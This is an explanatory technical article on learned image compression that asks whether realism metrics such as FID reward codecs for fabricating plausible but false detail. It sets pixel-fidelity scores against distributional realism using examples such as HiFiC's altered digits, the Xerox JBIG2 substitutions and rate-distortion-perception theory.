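# Realism scores and pixel fidelity in lossy image compression: do the metrics reward plausible fabrication?

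## How learned image codecs work and how they are scored

Lossy image compression shrinks a picture file by discarding some of its information. A codec has an encoder, which turns the original picture (the source image) into a compressed file, and a decoder, which turns that file back into a picture (the reconstruction). In a learned codec, neural networks trained on large collections of photographs do most of the encoding and decoding. The best learned codecs produce sharp, natural-looking pictures from very small files, partly by filling in detail that the file does not contain. This detail can be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) shows a photograph of a camera lens on which an engraved 8 became a clean, sharp 6 after compression.

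The codec was HiFiC, described in Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues' *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression* (2020), in the version that produces the smallest files. The photograph came from CLIC2020, a standard test collection, according to the project page of the University of Innsbruck's *Semantic Changes in Learned Image Compression (SCLIC)*. It measured 2040 by 1365 pixels and was compressed to 0.09 bits per pixel (bpp), which is the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels. The compressed file was about 31 kilobytes, compared with 8.4 megabytes for the same picture in uncompressed 24-bit colour. The crop with the digit covers 64 by 64 pixels, or 0.15% of the picture.

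### From picture to file and back

JPEG converts each block of 8 by 8 pixels into frequency coefficients, divides and rounds them, and packs the resulting integers without further loss. A learned codec follows the same outline but replaces the hand-designed parts with trained networks. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) sets out the usual notation.

The encoder network $f$ maps the source image $x$ to a latent $y = f(x)$, a coarse grid with many numbers at each position. In HiFiC, each position represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels and holds 220 numbers, compared with 768 in the block itself (256 pixels in three colours). The codec then rounds the latent to integers, $\hat{y} = Q(y)$, a deliberately lossy step called quantisation. Rounding has no useful slope for the learning algorithm to follow, so during training many codecs add random noise of up to half a unit instead.

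Entropy coding packs the integers into bits. Another network estimates the probability of each value, and an arithmetic coder uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a value of probability $p$, so a value with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a value with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Most modern codecs also send a small second latent, the hyperprior, which describes the statistics of the main latent and makes the probability estimates more accurate. Entropy coding is lossless, so the decoder recovers $\hat{y}$ exactly. The decoder network $g$ then produces the reconstruction $\hat{x} = g(\hat{y})$.

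Training adjusts all these networks together to minimise a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = R + \lambda D(x, \hat{x})$$

$R$ is the expected number of bits. $D$ is the distortion, a measured difference between a reconstruction and its own source. The constant $\lambda$ sets the price of distortion in bits, so a larger $\lambda$ gives bigger files and closer pictures. (Some papers, HiFiC's among them, attach $\lambda$ to the rate instead, which reverses its meaning.)

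The reconstruction depends heavily on the choice of $D$. Suppose $D$ is mean squared error and the bits the codec keeps fit an 8 and a 6 equally well. The reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is then the average of the two digits, which is sharp where they agree and grey along the one stroke where they differ. This averaging causes the blur typical of codecs trained on squared error.

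### Generative decoders

HiFiC adds a generative adversarial network, or GAN. During training a second network, the discriminator, receives either a source image or a reconstruction, together with the latent, and estimates the probability $D_{\text{adv}}$ that the picture is real. The codec's loss becomes

$$\lambda R + k_M\,\text{MSE} + k_P\,\text{LPIPS} - \beta \log D_{\text{adv}}(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$$

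where LPIPS is a perceptual distance defined below and $k_M$, $k_P$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term penalises reconstructions that the discriminator classifies as fake. A half-grey stroke is easy to classify that way, so this term pushes the decoder towards a definite digit, whether or not the file settles which one.

The other terms tie the output to the source. Mentzer and colleagues point out that without the distortion terms, and with a discriminator that does not receive the latent, the decoder could in theory do well by producing a natural image unrelated to its input. They also warn against using HiFiC for medical images or important documents.

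Diffusion models achieve a similar result by learning to remove noise from pictures. To generate a picture, the network starts from noise and removes it in repeated steps. In a codec, the compressed data guide each step. Yang and Mandt (2026), in *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression*, describe most such codecs as "compress-then-refine" systems. The encoder sends a description of the picture, which may be a quantised latent, a blurry preliminary reconstruction, or a text caption with some spatial information. The decoder then generates a picture that is plausible given that description. If it uses fresh random noise each time, one file can yield different reconstructions. Hofer and Böhme varied the noise in one diffusion codec, CDC, and still found changes of meaning.

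Repeated cleaning is slow, so recent codecs do it in a single pass. In *Preserve to Compress*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) timed an older multi-step codec, DiffEIC, at 5.2 seconds per small test image and their own one-step codec at 0.19 seconds. Their model has about 2.8 billion parameters, which supply whatever detail the file leaves out. These parameters don't count towards bits per pixel because the receiver already has them. Zhou and colleagues argue that as these models improve, fidelity to the particular source becomes harder to achieve than realism.

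### JPEG AI

Learned compression now has an official standard, JPEG AI, which the JPEG committee calls the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end learning. Its core part is dated March 2025 in the ITU's *JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* (2025) and September 2025 in the joint edition from ISO (2025). The trained parameters are an integral part of the standard but are too large to print in it.

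The pipeline resembles the one above. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) describes how the encoder splits the picture into a primary and a secondary colour component, then applies an analysis transform, latent prediction and arithmetic coding to both. Decoders come in three levels of complexity so that phones and servers can decode the same file.

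JPEG lists surveillance and autonomous vehicles among the standard's target applications. Hofer and Böhme had objected to both uses before its publication, arguing that saved bandwidth does not justify the risk of wrongful convictions and fatal accidents.

### What each score takes as its input

Developers compare codecs by scores, which fall into four families.

| Family | Scores | Input to the computation |
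|---|---|---|
| Full-reference | MSE, PSNR, MS-SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS | One reconstruction and its own source |
| No-reference | NIQE | One reconstruction alone |
| Distributional | FID, KID, CMMD | A set of reconstructions and a set of real images |
| Human | Mean opinion score, pairwise choice | Viewers' answers |

**Full-reference metrics.** Mean squared error averages the squared difference between corresponding pixel values. For $N$ values,

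$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, with a peak value of 255, the maximum for an 8-bit pixel. An MSE of 65 gives about 30 dB, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. Pixel fidelity means closeness in this sense. Every pixel has equal weight, so the crop with the digit counts for only 4,096 of the roughly 2.8 million pixels in the lens photograph.

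MS-SSIM, the multi-scale structural similarity index, compares small windows instead of single pixels. For each pair of windows it computes the similarity of their contrast ($c$) and the correlation of their patterns ($s$), repeats this on successively shrunken copies of the two pictures, and adds a comparison of brightness ($l$) at the coarsest scale:

$$\text{MS-SSIM} = l_M^{\alpha_M}\prod_{j=1}^{M} c_j^{\beta_j}\, s_j^{\gamma_j}$$

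The usual number of scales $M$ is five, and identical pictures score 1.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) moves the comparison inside a neural network. Both pictures pass through a network trained to classify photographs, and the metric compares the internal activations, or feature maps. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes it as a weighted squared error:

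$$\text{LPIPS}(x,\hat{x}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\text{MSE}\!\left(\tilde{x}^{(i)}_j, \tilde{\hat{x}}^{(i)}_j\right)$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{(i)}_j$ is the normalised $j$-th feature map at stage $i$ of the network, and lower totals are better. The weights $w_{ij}$ come from human judgements. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 judgements by showing people an original patch and two distorted versions and asking which version was closer to the original. Each judgement took about three seconds. The patches were 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep high-level meaning out of the judgements. LPIPS values from versions built on different networks are not interchangeable.

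DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also works on feature maps, but it summarises each map over the whole picture before comparing:

$$\text{DISTS} = 1 - \sum_{i,j}\left(\alpha_{ij}\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+c_1} + \beta_{ij}\frac{2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+c_2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ are the means, variances and covariance of the paired feature maps. The fraction with the means measures texture and, by design, barely changes when blades of grass shift within a lawn. The fraction with the covariance measures structure and depends on where things are.

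The natural image quality evaluator (NIQE) is a no-reference metric, meaning it scores an image without comparing it to the source. It computes hand-designed statistics from the image's sharper patches and measures how far they are from the statistics of unmodified photographs. Lower scores are better.

**Distributional metrics.** Realism, as compression researchers use the word, means that reconstructions as a set are statistically indistinguishable from real images, whatever their sources showed. Beyond some point a codec can gain realism only by accepting more distortion, a result known as the perception-distortion trade-off. The usual proxy for realism is FID, the Fréchet inception distance. A classification network called Inception turns every picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. FID then fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the lists from the real images and another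 to those from the reconstructions, and measures the distance between the two:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The means are $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$, and the covariance matrices are $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$. The real images are normally the source images, but the formula does not take into account which reconstruction belongs to which source.

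Estimating covariances in 2,048 dimensions takes thousands of samples, and compression test sets hold a few hundred pictures at most. A codec's FID is therefore computed on patches rather than whole scenes. Mentzer and colleagues cut each picture into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, then shifted the grid by 128 pixels in both directions and cut again. This gave 28,650 patches from the 428 CLIC2020 images and 6,573 from the 100 DIV2K images. Kodak, a widely used set of 24 photographs, yields only 192, so they reported no FID for it. Zhou and colleagues still used this patch method in November 2026.

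KID, the kernel inception distance, keeps the Inception features and drops the assumption that they follow a Gaussian. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that returns a high value for similar feature lists, and compares similarity within each set to similarity across the sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are features of two real images, and $g$ and $g'$ are features of two reconstructions. The formula gives the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which KID computes with a cubic polynomial kernel. KID's estimate, unlike FID's, has no systematic bias in small samples. CMMD applies the same formula, with a Gaussian kernel, to features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

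**Human ratings.** A mean opinion score is the average of the grades viewers give pictures on a fixed scale. The JPEG committee tested JPEG AI with a related method, the double-stimulus continuous quality scale, in which viewers grade both the source and the reconstruction without knowing which is which. In a pairwise test, viewers choose between two reconstructions. In the HiFiC study, 14 participants made 4,876 such choices, each time picking the reconstruction that looked closer to the source, which was always on screen. Researchers often convert such choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

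### Comparing codecs at equal score

A codec does not have a single PSNR or a single LPIPS. It has a curve, since larger files give better scores. BD-rate, named after Gisle Bjøntegaard, who proposed the calculation at a standards meeting in 2001, reduces the gap between two such curves to one percentage: the average change in bitrate at equal score. Herglotz, Och and colleagues (2023), in *The Bjøntegaard Bible*, give the procedure in full. The experimenter runs both codecs at several settings, often four, and draws a smooth curve through each codec's points, with the logarithm of the bitrate as a function of the score $q$. The average gap between the curves, over the range of scores that both codecs reach, gives

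$$\text{BD-rate} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{q_{hi}-q_{lo}}\int_{q_{lo}}^{q_{hi}}\left[\ln R_{test}(q) - \ln R_{anchor}(q)\right]dq\right) - 1$$

A BD-rate of −30% means that the test codec needs on average 30% fewer bits than the anchor, the codec it is compared with. BD-rate averages logarithms, so a codec that needs half the anchor's bits over one half of the range and double over the other half scores zero. Herglotz and colleagues therefore advise also plotting the difference between the curves. They found average errors below half a percentage point in the classic use with PSNR, and errors of up to five points in other uses.

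The percentage can also change greatly depending on which score the experimenter holds equal. Zhou and colleagues compared two one-step diffusion codecs, DiT-IC and StableCodec, on the Kodak images. DiT-IC needed 34% fewer bits than StableCodec at equal LPIPS, but 7.6% more at equal DISTS and 54% more at equal PSNR.

Figures for JPEG AI need the same care. JPEG reports a saving of about 30% over the best conventional standards at equal quality as judged by viewers. *Overview of Variable Rate Coding in JPEG AI* (Jiao, Brand and colleagues, 2025) reports average savings across seven metrics of 13.1% for the simpler profile and 19.2% for the more complex one, compared with the still-image mode of the video standard VVC. JPEG also names seven metrics for its own evaluation, all of them full-reference.

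### Blur, artefacts, fabrication and omission

Blur removes detail and leaves the picture visibly soft. An artefact is a pattern that plainly comes from the codec, such as JPEG's square blocks. Viewers can see that either one has damaged the picture. Hofer and Böhme compressed one photograph with HiFiC and with ordinary JPEG to the same size, 0.46 bits per pixel. In the JPEG version, a row of numbers was hard to read and looked unreliable. In the HiFiC version, the row was perfectly readable, but 2264-7668 had become 2254-7664. Google's character-recognition software read the altered digits too.

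Those digits are a fabrication, meaning plausible content in a reconstruction that was not in the source. In an omission, something in the source disappears and ordinary-looking picture fills the gap. The lens photograph has both errors, since the reconstruction added the 6 and lost the 8. In the same researchers' examples, a church tower lost its cross and a park lost the people in it. A car's lit brake lights went dark even at the largest of HiFiC's three file sizes.

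Hofer and Böhme use the word miscompression for any change of meaning that neural compression causes, whether by addition or by loss. A change counts if a person asked to describe that part of the picture would describe it differently. Redrawn grass or fabric would usually be described the same way, even if few blades or threads match the source, so they left altered textures out of their classification.

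A viewer who sees only the reconstruction can recognise blur and blocking, but a fabricated or missing object may leave no trace. Scores therefore need to distinguish a sharp 8 that was in the original image from an equally sharp 6 that was not.

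## The case for pixel fidelity

Pixel error distinguishes the true 8 from the false 6. Every pixel where the 6 differs from the 8 lowers the PSNR, however natural the 6 looks, while FID does not compare each reconstruction with its own source. PSNR also needs no learned model, and two laboratories that compute it the same way on the same pair of images will get the same number, even decades apart.

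The strongest argument for pixel error is that a decoder cannot reduce its expected squared error by inventing details that the compressed file does not determine.

### Why the lowest squared error gives a blur

A decoder receives a file $b$. Many different source images could have produced that same file, some of them likelier than others. Let $X$ be the unknown source, $m$ the average of all these candidates weighted by their probabilities, and $a$ the picture that the decoder outputs. Then

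$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert X-a\rVert^2 \mid b\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert X-m\rVert^2 \mid b\right] + \lVert a-m\rVert^2$$

The cross term drops out because $X-m$ averages to zero. The first term on the right is the spread of the candidates, which the decoder can't change. The second is zero only if the decoder outputs $m$. Any other picture adds its squared distance from $m$ to the expected error, which is why perfect realism increases pixel error.

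A pixel on the stroke that distinguishes an 8 from a 6 might have a value of 50 (dark) if the digit is an 8 and 200 (light) if it is a 6. If the two digits are equally likely, a decoder that outputs 125 has a squared error of 5,625 either way. A decoder that picks one digit has an error of zero half the time and 22,500 the other half, which averages 11,250. An intermediate value still minimizes the expected error when one digit is much more likely. If the 8 has a probability of 80%, the best output is 80, with an expected error of 3,600, compared with 4,500 for always drawing the 8.

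The shade of grey therefore reflects how likely the stroke is to be there, and a viewer who sees a half-formed stroke has reason not to rely on it. JPEG's visible artefacts are a similar warning, although they come from rounding coefficients rather than averaging over candidates.

This warning is strong only when the odds are fairly even. For example, a church tower might have a cross on top in 5% of the candidate sources and bare sky in the other 95%. If the cross differs from the sky by 150 levels, the average differs from the sky by only 7.5 levels, which most viewers would miss. If the real tower had a cross, the reconstruction has lost it with no visible blur. A decoder also learns its odds from training photographs, so it can assign a high probability to the wrong content when a picture is unlike them. Researchers have found that a codec trained on squared error can change the meaning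 of images.

### Who scores codecs this way

Developers of conventional codecs have relied on PSNR for decades. Lu and colleagues describe classical learned codecs as also optimised mainly for signal fidelity, with measures such as mean squared error. They list 15 representative codecs by BD-rate. The earliest, from 2017, needed 67.8% more bits than the anchor, and one from 2026 needed 19.7% fewer, but they caution that test conditions varied too much for an exact ranking.

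They also observe that the criteria for perceptual and machine-oriented coding are less standardised than those for fidelity. This is a practical argument for pixel error, because tracking whether codecs have improved since 2017 requires a metric that has not changed since then.

### Realistic pictures with worse pixel error

In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Extreme Learned Image Compression*, Agustsson, Tschannen and colleagues (2018) posed an early challenge to pixel fidelity. They trained a GAN codec to work below 0.1 bits per pixel, where a file cannot hold a picture's full content, and to synthesise what was missing. On street scenes, its realistic reconstructions had a squared error 4.2 dB worse, or about 2.6 times higher, than those of BPG, a conventional codec based on the HEVC video standard. The same network trained on squared error alone reached a higher PSNR than the GAN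 codec, but its pictures were blurry.

Agustsson and colleagues concluded that PSNR was the wrong metric for this task. If a codec replaces one patch of leaves with another, they argued, PSNR essentially measures how much leaves vary and barely reflects how good the new ones look. They instead ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each pair of codecs, 20 participants saw two reconstructions side by side, along with the original, and chose the reconstruction they preferred. This gave 480 choices per pair on the Kodak images and 400 on each of two other sets. The researchers used three easy test questions to exclude careless participants.

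Viewers chose the GAN codec most of the time, even when BPG used 95% more bits on Kodak and 124% more on RAISE1K, another set of photographs. At the GAN codec's largest file sizes, BPG needed only 21% to 49% more bits to match it. In later tests, codecs with high PSNR also needed far more bits to get equal ratings from viewers.

So squared error poorly predicted what people preferred at these very small file sizes. A defender of pixel fidelity can accept this but object that the participants were choosing the picture they liked better. They were not asked whether a particular window or street sign had been in the source. Agustsson and colleagues themselves expected PSNR and MS-SSIM to become more meaningful as bitrates rise.

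Another of their results is harder for a defender of pixel fidelity to dismiss. They ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on, on the decoded street scenes. Its labels were considerably more accurate on pictures from the generative codecs than on those from BPG or the codec trained on squared error. Blur may not invent detail, but it too can remove recognisable content. The comparison was uneven, however, because the generative codecs were trained with label maps and the others were not.

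### A false digit that scores well

The more serious weakness of pixel error is that it does not measure how much an image's meaning has changed. For example, a greyscale picture of one million pixels containing a small digit could be damaged in three different ways.

| Damage | Mean squared error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Half-formed grey stroke: 200 pixels off by 75 levels | 1.125 | 47.6 dB |
| False digit: 200 pixels off by 150 levels | 4.5 | 41.6 dB |
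| Harmless grain over the whole picture, standard deviation 5 | 25 | 34.15 dB |

The false digit adds $200 \times 150^2 = 4{,}500{,}000$ to the sum of squared errors, or 4.5 per pixel averaged over the image. The grain adds an average of $5^2 = 25$ per pixel. Most viewers would not mind the grain, or would not notice it, yet the picture with the false digit scores more than 7 dB better, and it would still score higher than the grainy copy with five false digits of that size.

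Within the digit, PSNR behaves as its defenders say it does, and the grey stroke scores 6 dB higher than the false one. But PSNR averages errors over the whole picture, so a small digit has little effect on the score, and even less in a larger picture. In a 12-megapixel photograph, the same false digit leaves a PSNR of 52.4 dB, which developers would normally take to mean a nearly perfect copy.

A codec trained on squared error inherits this weighting. The encoder allocates bits where they reduce squared error most, and a large area of busy foliage has more error to remove than one small digit. Agustsson and colleagues criticised PSNR and MS-SSIM for favouring exact local structure over texture and overall layout at very low bitrates.

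### The Xerox photocopiers

Digits changed in compressed images years before generative codecs existed. David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* reports that the problem was discovered in July 2013, when a Xerox WorkCentre scan of a construction plan labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. Character recognition was turned off, so the machine had altered the image itself. One model made the same errors every time, while another produced different wrong numbers in three scans of the same plan. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, and the error was noticed only because such tables usually run in ascending order.

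The copiers stored scans without a neural network, in JBIG2, a format for black-and-white pages. *Dictionary Design for Text Image Compression with JBIG2* (Ye and Cosman, 2001) explains the kind of matching they used. The encoder extracts each connected black shape, usually one character, and looks for the most similar shape in a dictionary built from the page. If the mismatch is below a preset threshold, the file stores only a pointer, and the decoder pastes in the dictionary's shape. Otherwise, the encoder adds the new shape to the dictionary. A small 6 that is close enough to a stored 8 therefore comes out as a crisp 8. Kriesel printed and scanned pages of numbers in 7-point type and found many such eights. They all had the same small dent on the left side, a sign that the machine had copied a whole patch.

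In Ye and Cosman's encoder, the mismatch is the percentage of pixels that differ. For black-and-white shapes this is mean squared error, since each differing pixel counts as 1 and each matching pixel as 0. The matching criterion in the Xerox copiers is not publicly known, so nobody can say that squared error itself caused their errors. But twelve years before those errors, Ye and Cosman had warned that substitutions were inevitable in this mode, and that how often they occurred depended on the matching criterion and the threshold.

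The protective blur was missing because a black-and-white page has no grey. When each pixel must be black or white, choosing the likelier colour minimizes expected squared error, and the result looks sharp even where the two colours are almost equally likely. Pasting whole shapes from a dictionary removes any remaining sign of uncertainty. The averaging argument therefore holds only for decoders that can output averages.

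Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July and went public a week later. In *Update on Scanning Issue*, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin wrote on 7 August that customers would not see substitutions at the factory settings. The next day he acknowledged that the user guides had warned of them in the strongest compression mode, which the menu called "normal". On 11 August he reported that a software bug allowed substitutions at the default and highest quality settings too.

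In a question-and-answer sheet, Xerox (2013) said the problem occurred only when scanning to digital files and associated it with "stress documents", such as pages with small type or pages already scanned several times. Kriesel countered that characters perfectly readable on the original could also change. The first patches came out on 22 August. According to Kriesel, they removed pattern matching altogether, after the bug had reached hundreds of thousands of machines over eight years.

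Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) responded by restricting the method. Johnson (2015), in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, reported that from 16 March 2015 federal agencies could no longer use pattern matching and substitution for scans with legal significance. The 2017 version of the BSI's scanning guideline accepts lossy compression in general but forbids symbol coding, the family of methods that reuses stored shapes. The reason, given in a footnote, is that even with a correct implementation, nobody can establish with certainty that the scan matches the original in content. The guideline bases this rule on the kind of error a method can make and sets no limit on the amount of pixel error.

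### Local error and larger files

Defenders of pixel fidelity can reply that the problem is averaging the error over the whole picture, and that a codec should be judged by its worst region. In the example above, a window of 32 by 32 pixels around the false digit has a PSNR of only 11.7 dB, while the grainy picture stays near 34 dB in every window. Scoring each picture by its worst window therefore correctly ranks the grainy one higher.

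Experience with scanned text supports this reply. According to *Model-based Iterative Restoration for Binary Document Image Compression with Dictionary Learning* (2017), matching measures that weight clustered errors more heavily can produce fewer substitutions than a plain count of differing pixels. Ye and Cosman describe an alternative to pattern substitution in which the encoder alters only isolated specks of one or two pixels and codes the rest of each character exactly. This causes no substitutions except in tiny symbols, and with light cleaning of the page it still improved compression by about 40% over lossless coding.

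Photographs are harder to judge this way. Suppose a codec redraws a patch of gravel whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 50, and no stone in the new patch matches a stone in the old one. The expected squared error is then 5,000, or 11.1 dB, which is slightly worse than the window with the false digit. Yet hardly anyone would describe the two patches differently. A worst-region score can therefore identify places where a codec may have changed something important, but it will also flag many unimportant changes in texture.

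A stricter version caps the error at every pixel, as near-lossless codecs do. If no pixel can change by more than 10 levels, a stroke that differs from its background by 150 levels cannot vanish, though a very faint mark still can. This is probably the best guarantee available from limiting pixel error, but it requires much larger files than the ones that make generative codecs attractive.

Larger files generally help, because fewer candidate sources fit a longer description, and a lossless file leaves only one. The Xerox case is weak evidence against this rule. Kriesel, in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*, scanned at all three quality settings and got files of 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes, each with altered digits. But Dastin attributed the errors at the better settings to the bug and maintained that those settings made substitutions much rarer. HiFiC's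 altered row of numbers is more troubling, since ordinary JPEG gave a visible warning at the same file size. A generative decoder can use the extra bits to get closer to the source and still fill the remaining gap with sharp detail.

A high PSNR for the whole picture does not rule out the false digit either, unless it exceeds 41.6 dB on the one-megapixel picture or 52.4 dB on the 12-megapixel one. Adding bits only where such errors matter would take fewer bits than raising the quality of the whole picture. Hofer and Böhme propose running an automatic detector during encoding and giving more bits to areas at risk of a miscompression. The encoder would then have to recognise digits, crosses and brake lights, which it cannot do from squared error.

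## The case for realism as statistical likeness to real images

When a compressed file doesn't fully specify a detail, a decoder minimizes expected squared error by averaging the possibilities, which produces a blur unlike anything a camera would capture. Supporters of realism consider this a fault in its own right. They argue that a decoder should produce images that could have been photographs, and that optimizing for closeness to the source, by any measure, won't reliably achieve this.

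### Realism as a distance between distributions

The usual definition comes from image restoration, the repair of noisy or blurred pictures. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, defined the perceptual quality of a restoration method as

$$d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

Here $p_X$ is the distribution of real images, $p_{\hat{X}}$ is the distribution of the method's outputs, and $d$ is a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Lower values are better. Like FID, this measure does not depend on which output belongs to which source.

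The definition corresponds to a test that people can take. An observer sees one picture at a time, half of them real, and says whether each is real or processed. The best possible observer is right with probability

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{TV}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At zero, the observer might as well toss a coin.

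Suppose that compression has lost one detail, which was equally likely to be +1 or −1. Three decoders could fill the gap as follows.

| Decoder's output | Mean squared error | How often it shows the wrong value | Best observer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, the average | 1 | Always, though visibly | 100% |
| Always +1 | 2 | Half the time | 75% |
| +1 or −1 at random | 2 | Half the time | 50% |

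The average is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. The random guess is exact half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its mean squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. It is perfectly realistic but wrong half the time. Always answering +1 is wrong just as often, and although each answer is plausible on its own, the full set contains too many +1s. Realism therefore penalises a codec that always makes the same guess, but not one that guesses at random.

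Statistical likeness has some value. In the earlier example of church towers, 5% of the sources that fit a file had a cross and 95% had bare sky. Over 10,000 such towers, a decoder that always draws the most likely content loses all 500 crosses. A decoder that guesses in proportion to the odds draws about 500, so a historian counting crosses in the archive would get roughly the right total, but only about 25 would be on the right towers. This realistic decoder makes about 950 errors (475 invented crosses and 475 lost ones), while the first decoder makes 500.

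Blau and Michaeli saw the same bias towards the most likely content in an experiment. They added noise to grids of handwritten digits, drawn from a collection with one blank for every ten digits, and restored each grid to its most probable original. As the noise grew, blanks made up a growing share of the results.

### The price in pixel error

The perception-distortion function gives the best realism that any method can reach at a given average distortion $D$:

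$$P(D) = \min_{g\,:\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\,g(Y))]\,\le\, D} \; d\left(p_X,\, p_{g(Y)}\right)$$

$Y$ is the damaged picture or, in compression, the file. The minimum is over every method $g$, random or not, that maps $Y$ to an output $g(Y)$, and $\Delta$ is any full-reference distortion measure. Blau and Michaeli proved that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and that it is convex for most common divergences, so the tradeoff between distortion and realism is steepest at its two ends. When a method is already close to the minimum distortion, making it slightly more accurate requires a large loss of realism.

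The proof covers every distortion measure, so replacing squared error with MS-SSIM or LPIPS can weaken the trade-off but won't generally remove it. This is the main reason for scoring realism separately. Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 methods for enlarging pictures fourfold, using NIQE for realism and six different measures for distortion. Whichever distortion measure they used, no method did well on both realism and distortion. Among the methods that came closest, those with better realism had worse distortion.

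For squared error, the price of perfect realism has a ceiling. Recall that any output's expected error is the spread of the possible sources around their average $m$, plus the output's squared distance from $m$. Now let the decoder pick its output $\hat{X}$ at random from the sources that fit the file $b$, in proportion to their probabilities. Its expected squared distance from $m$ is then equal to the spread:

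$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert X-\hat{X}\rVert^2 \mid b\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert X-m\rVert^2 \mid b\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{X}-m\rVert^2 \mid b\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert X-m\rVert^2 \mid b\right]$$

Posterior sampling decodes each file by picking a source image at random, with each image's chance equal to the probability that it produced the file. Over all files, the outputs therefore have the same distribution as real images, which makes them perfectly realistic. The mean squared error is twice that of the decoder that minimizes it, which lowers PSNR by $10\log_{10}2$, or about 3 dB. Other methods can sometimes reach perfect realism with a smaller increase in error.

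A decoder can also stop part of the way. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the best possible compromise when the divergence is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one distribution has to be moved to turn it into the other. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), which applies the result to image restoration, gives it as

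$$D(P) = D^* + \left(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\right)^2$$

where $D^*$ is the minimum squared error and $P^*$ is the distance between the blurred averages and real images. The best decoder simply mixes the blurred average with a perfectly realistic picture. In the example with +1 and −1, both $D^*$ and $P^*$ are 1. An equal mix outputs +0.5 or −0.5 and has an error of 1.25, so closing half of the gap in realism costs a quarter of the full price. The guess still points the wrong way half the time, but it is fainter.

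### Adding the size of the file

Restoration starts from damage that has already happened, whereas a codec also chooses what to keep. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, therefore defined the rate-distortion-perception function, a step that Matsumoto (2018), in *Introducing the Perception-Distortion Tradeoff into the Rate-Distortion Theory of General Information Sources*, had also taken:

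$$R(D,P) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|X}} I(X;\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D,\;\; d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}}) \le P$$

The mutual information $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the number of bits the reconstruction carries about the source. For squared error, they proved that $R(D,0) \le R(D/2,\infty)$, which means that perfect realism with error $D$ needs no more bits than error $D/2$ with no realism requirement. This factor of two in error is the same 3 dB ceiling as before.

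The actual price depends on the source and on how strictly one defines realism. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, give formulas for a Gaussian source, a stream of independent random numbers that follow a bell curve. With a variance of 1 and $R$ bits per sample, the minimum error is $2^{-2R}$, and the error at perfect realism is

$$2^{-2R} + \left(1-\sqrt{1-2^{-2R}}\right)^2$$

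| Bits per sample | Minimum error | Each sample realistic | Whole sequence realistic, no shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.586 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 | 0.125 |

At half a bit, the reconstruction with the lowest error has a variance of 0.5, so it is too flat. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{2}$ restores the variance to 1 and raises the error by only 0.086, because this amplifies the signal the decoder received instead of adding random detail. At zero bits there is no signal to amplify, so all the variance has to come from random detail and the error doubles.

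The last column is for a stricter test, which requires the whole sequence to be distributed like a real one. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) points out that realism sample by sample doesn't constrain how the samples fit together. A short file can select only a limited number of sequences, so to meet the stricter test the decoder has to add randomness of its own, which incurs the full factor-of-two penalty at every rate.

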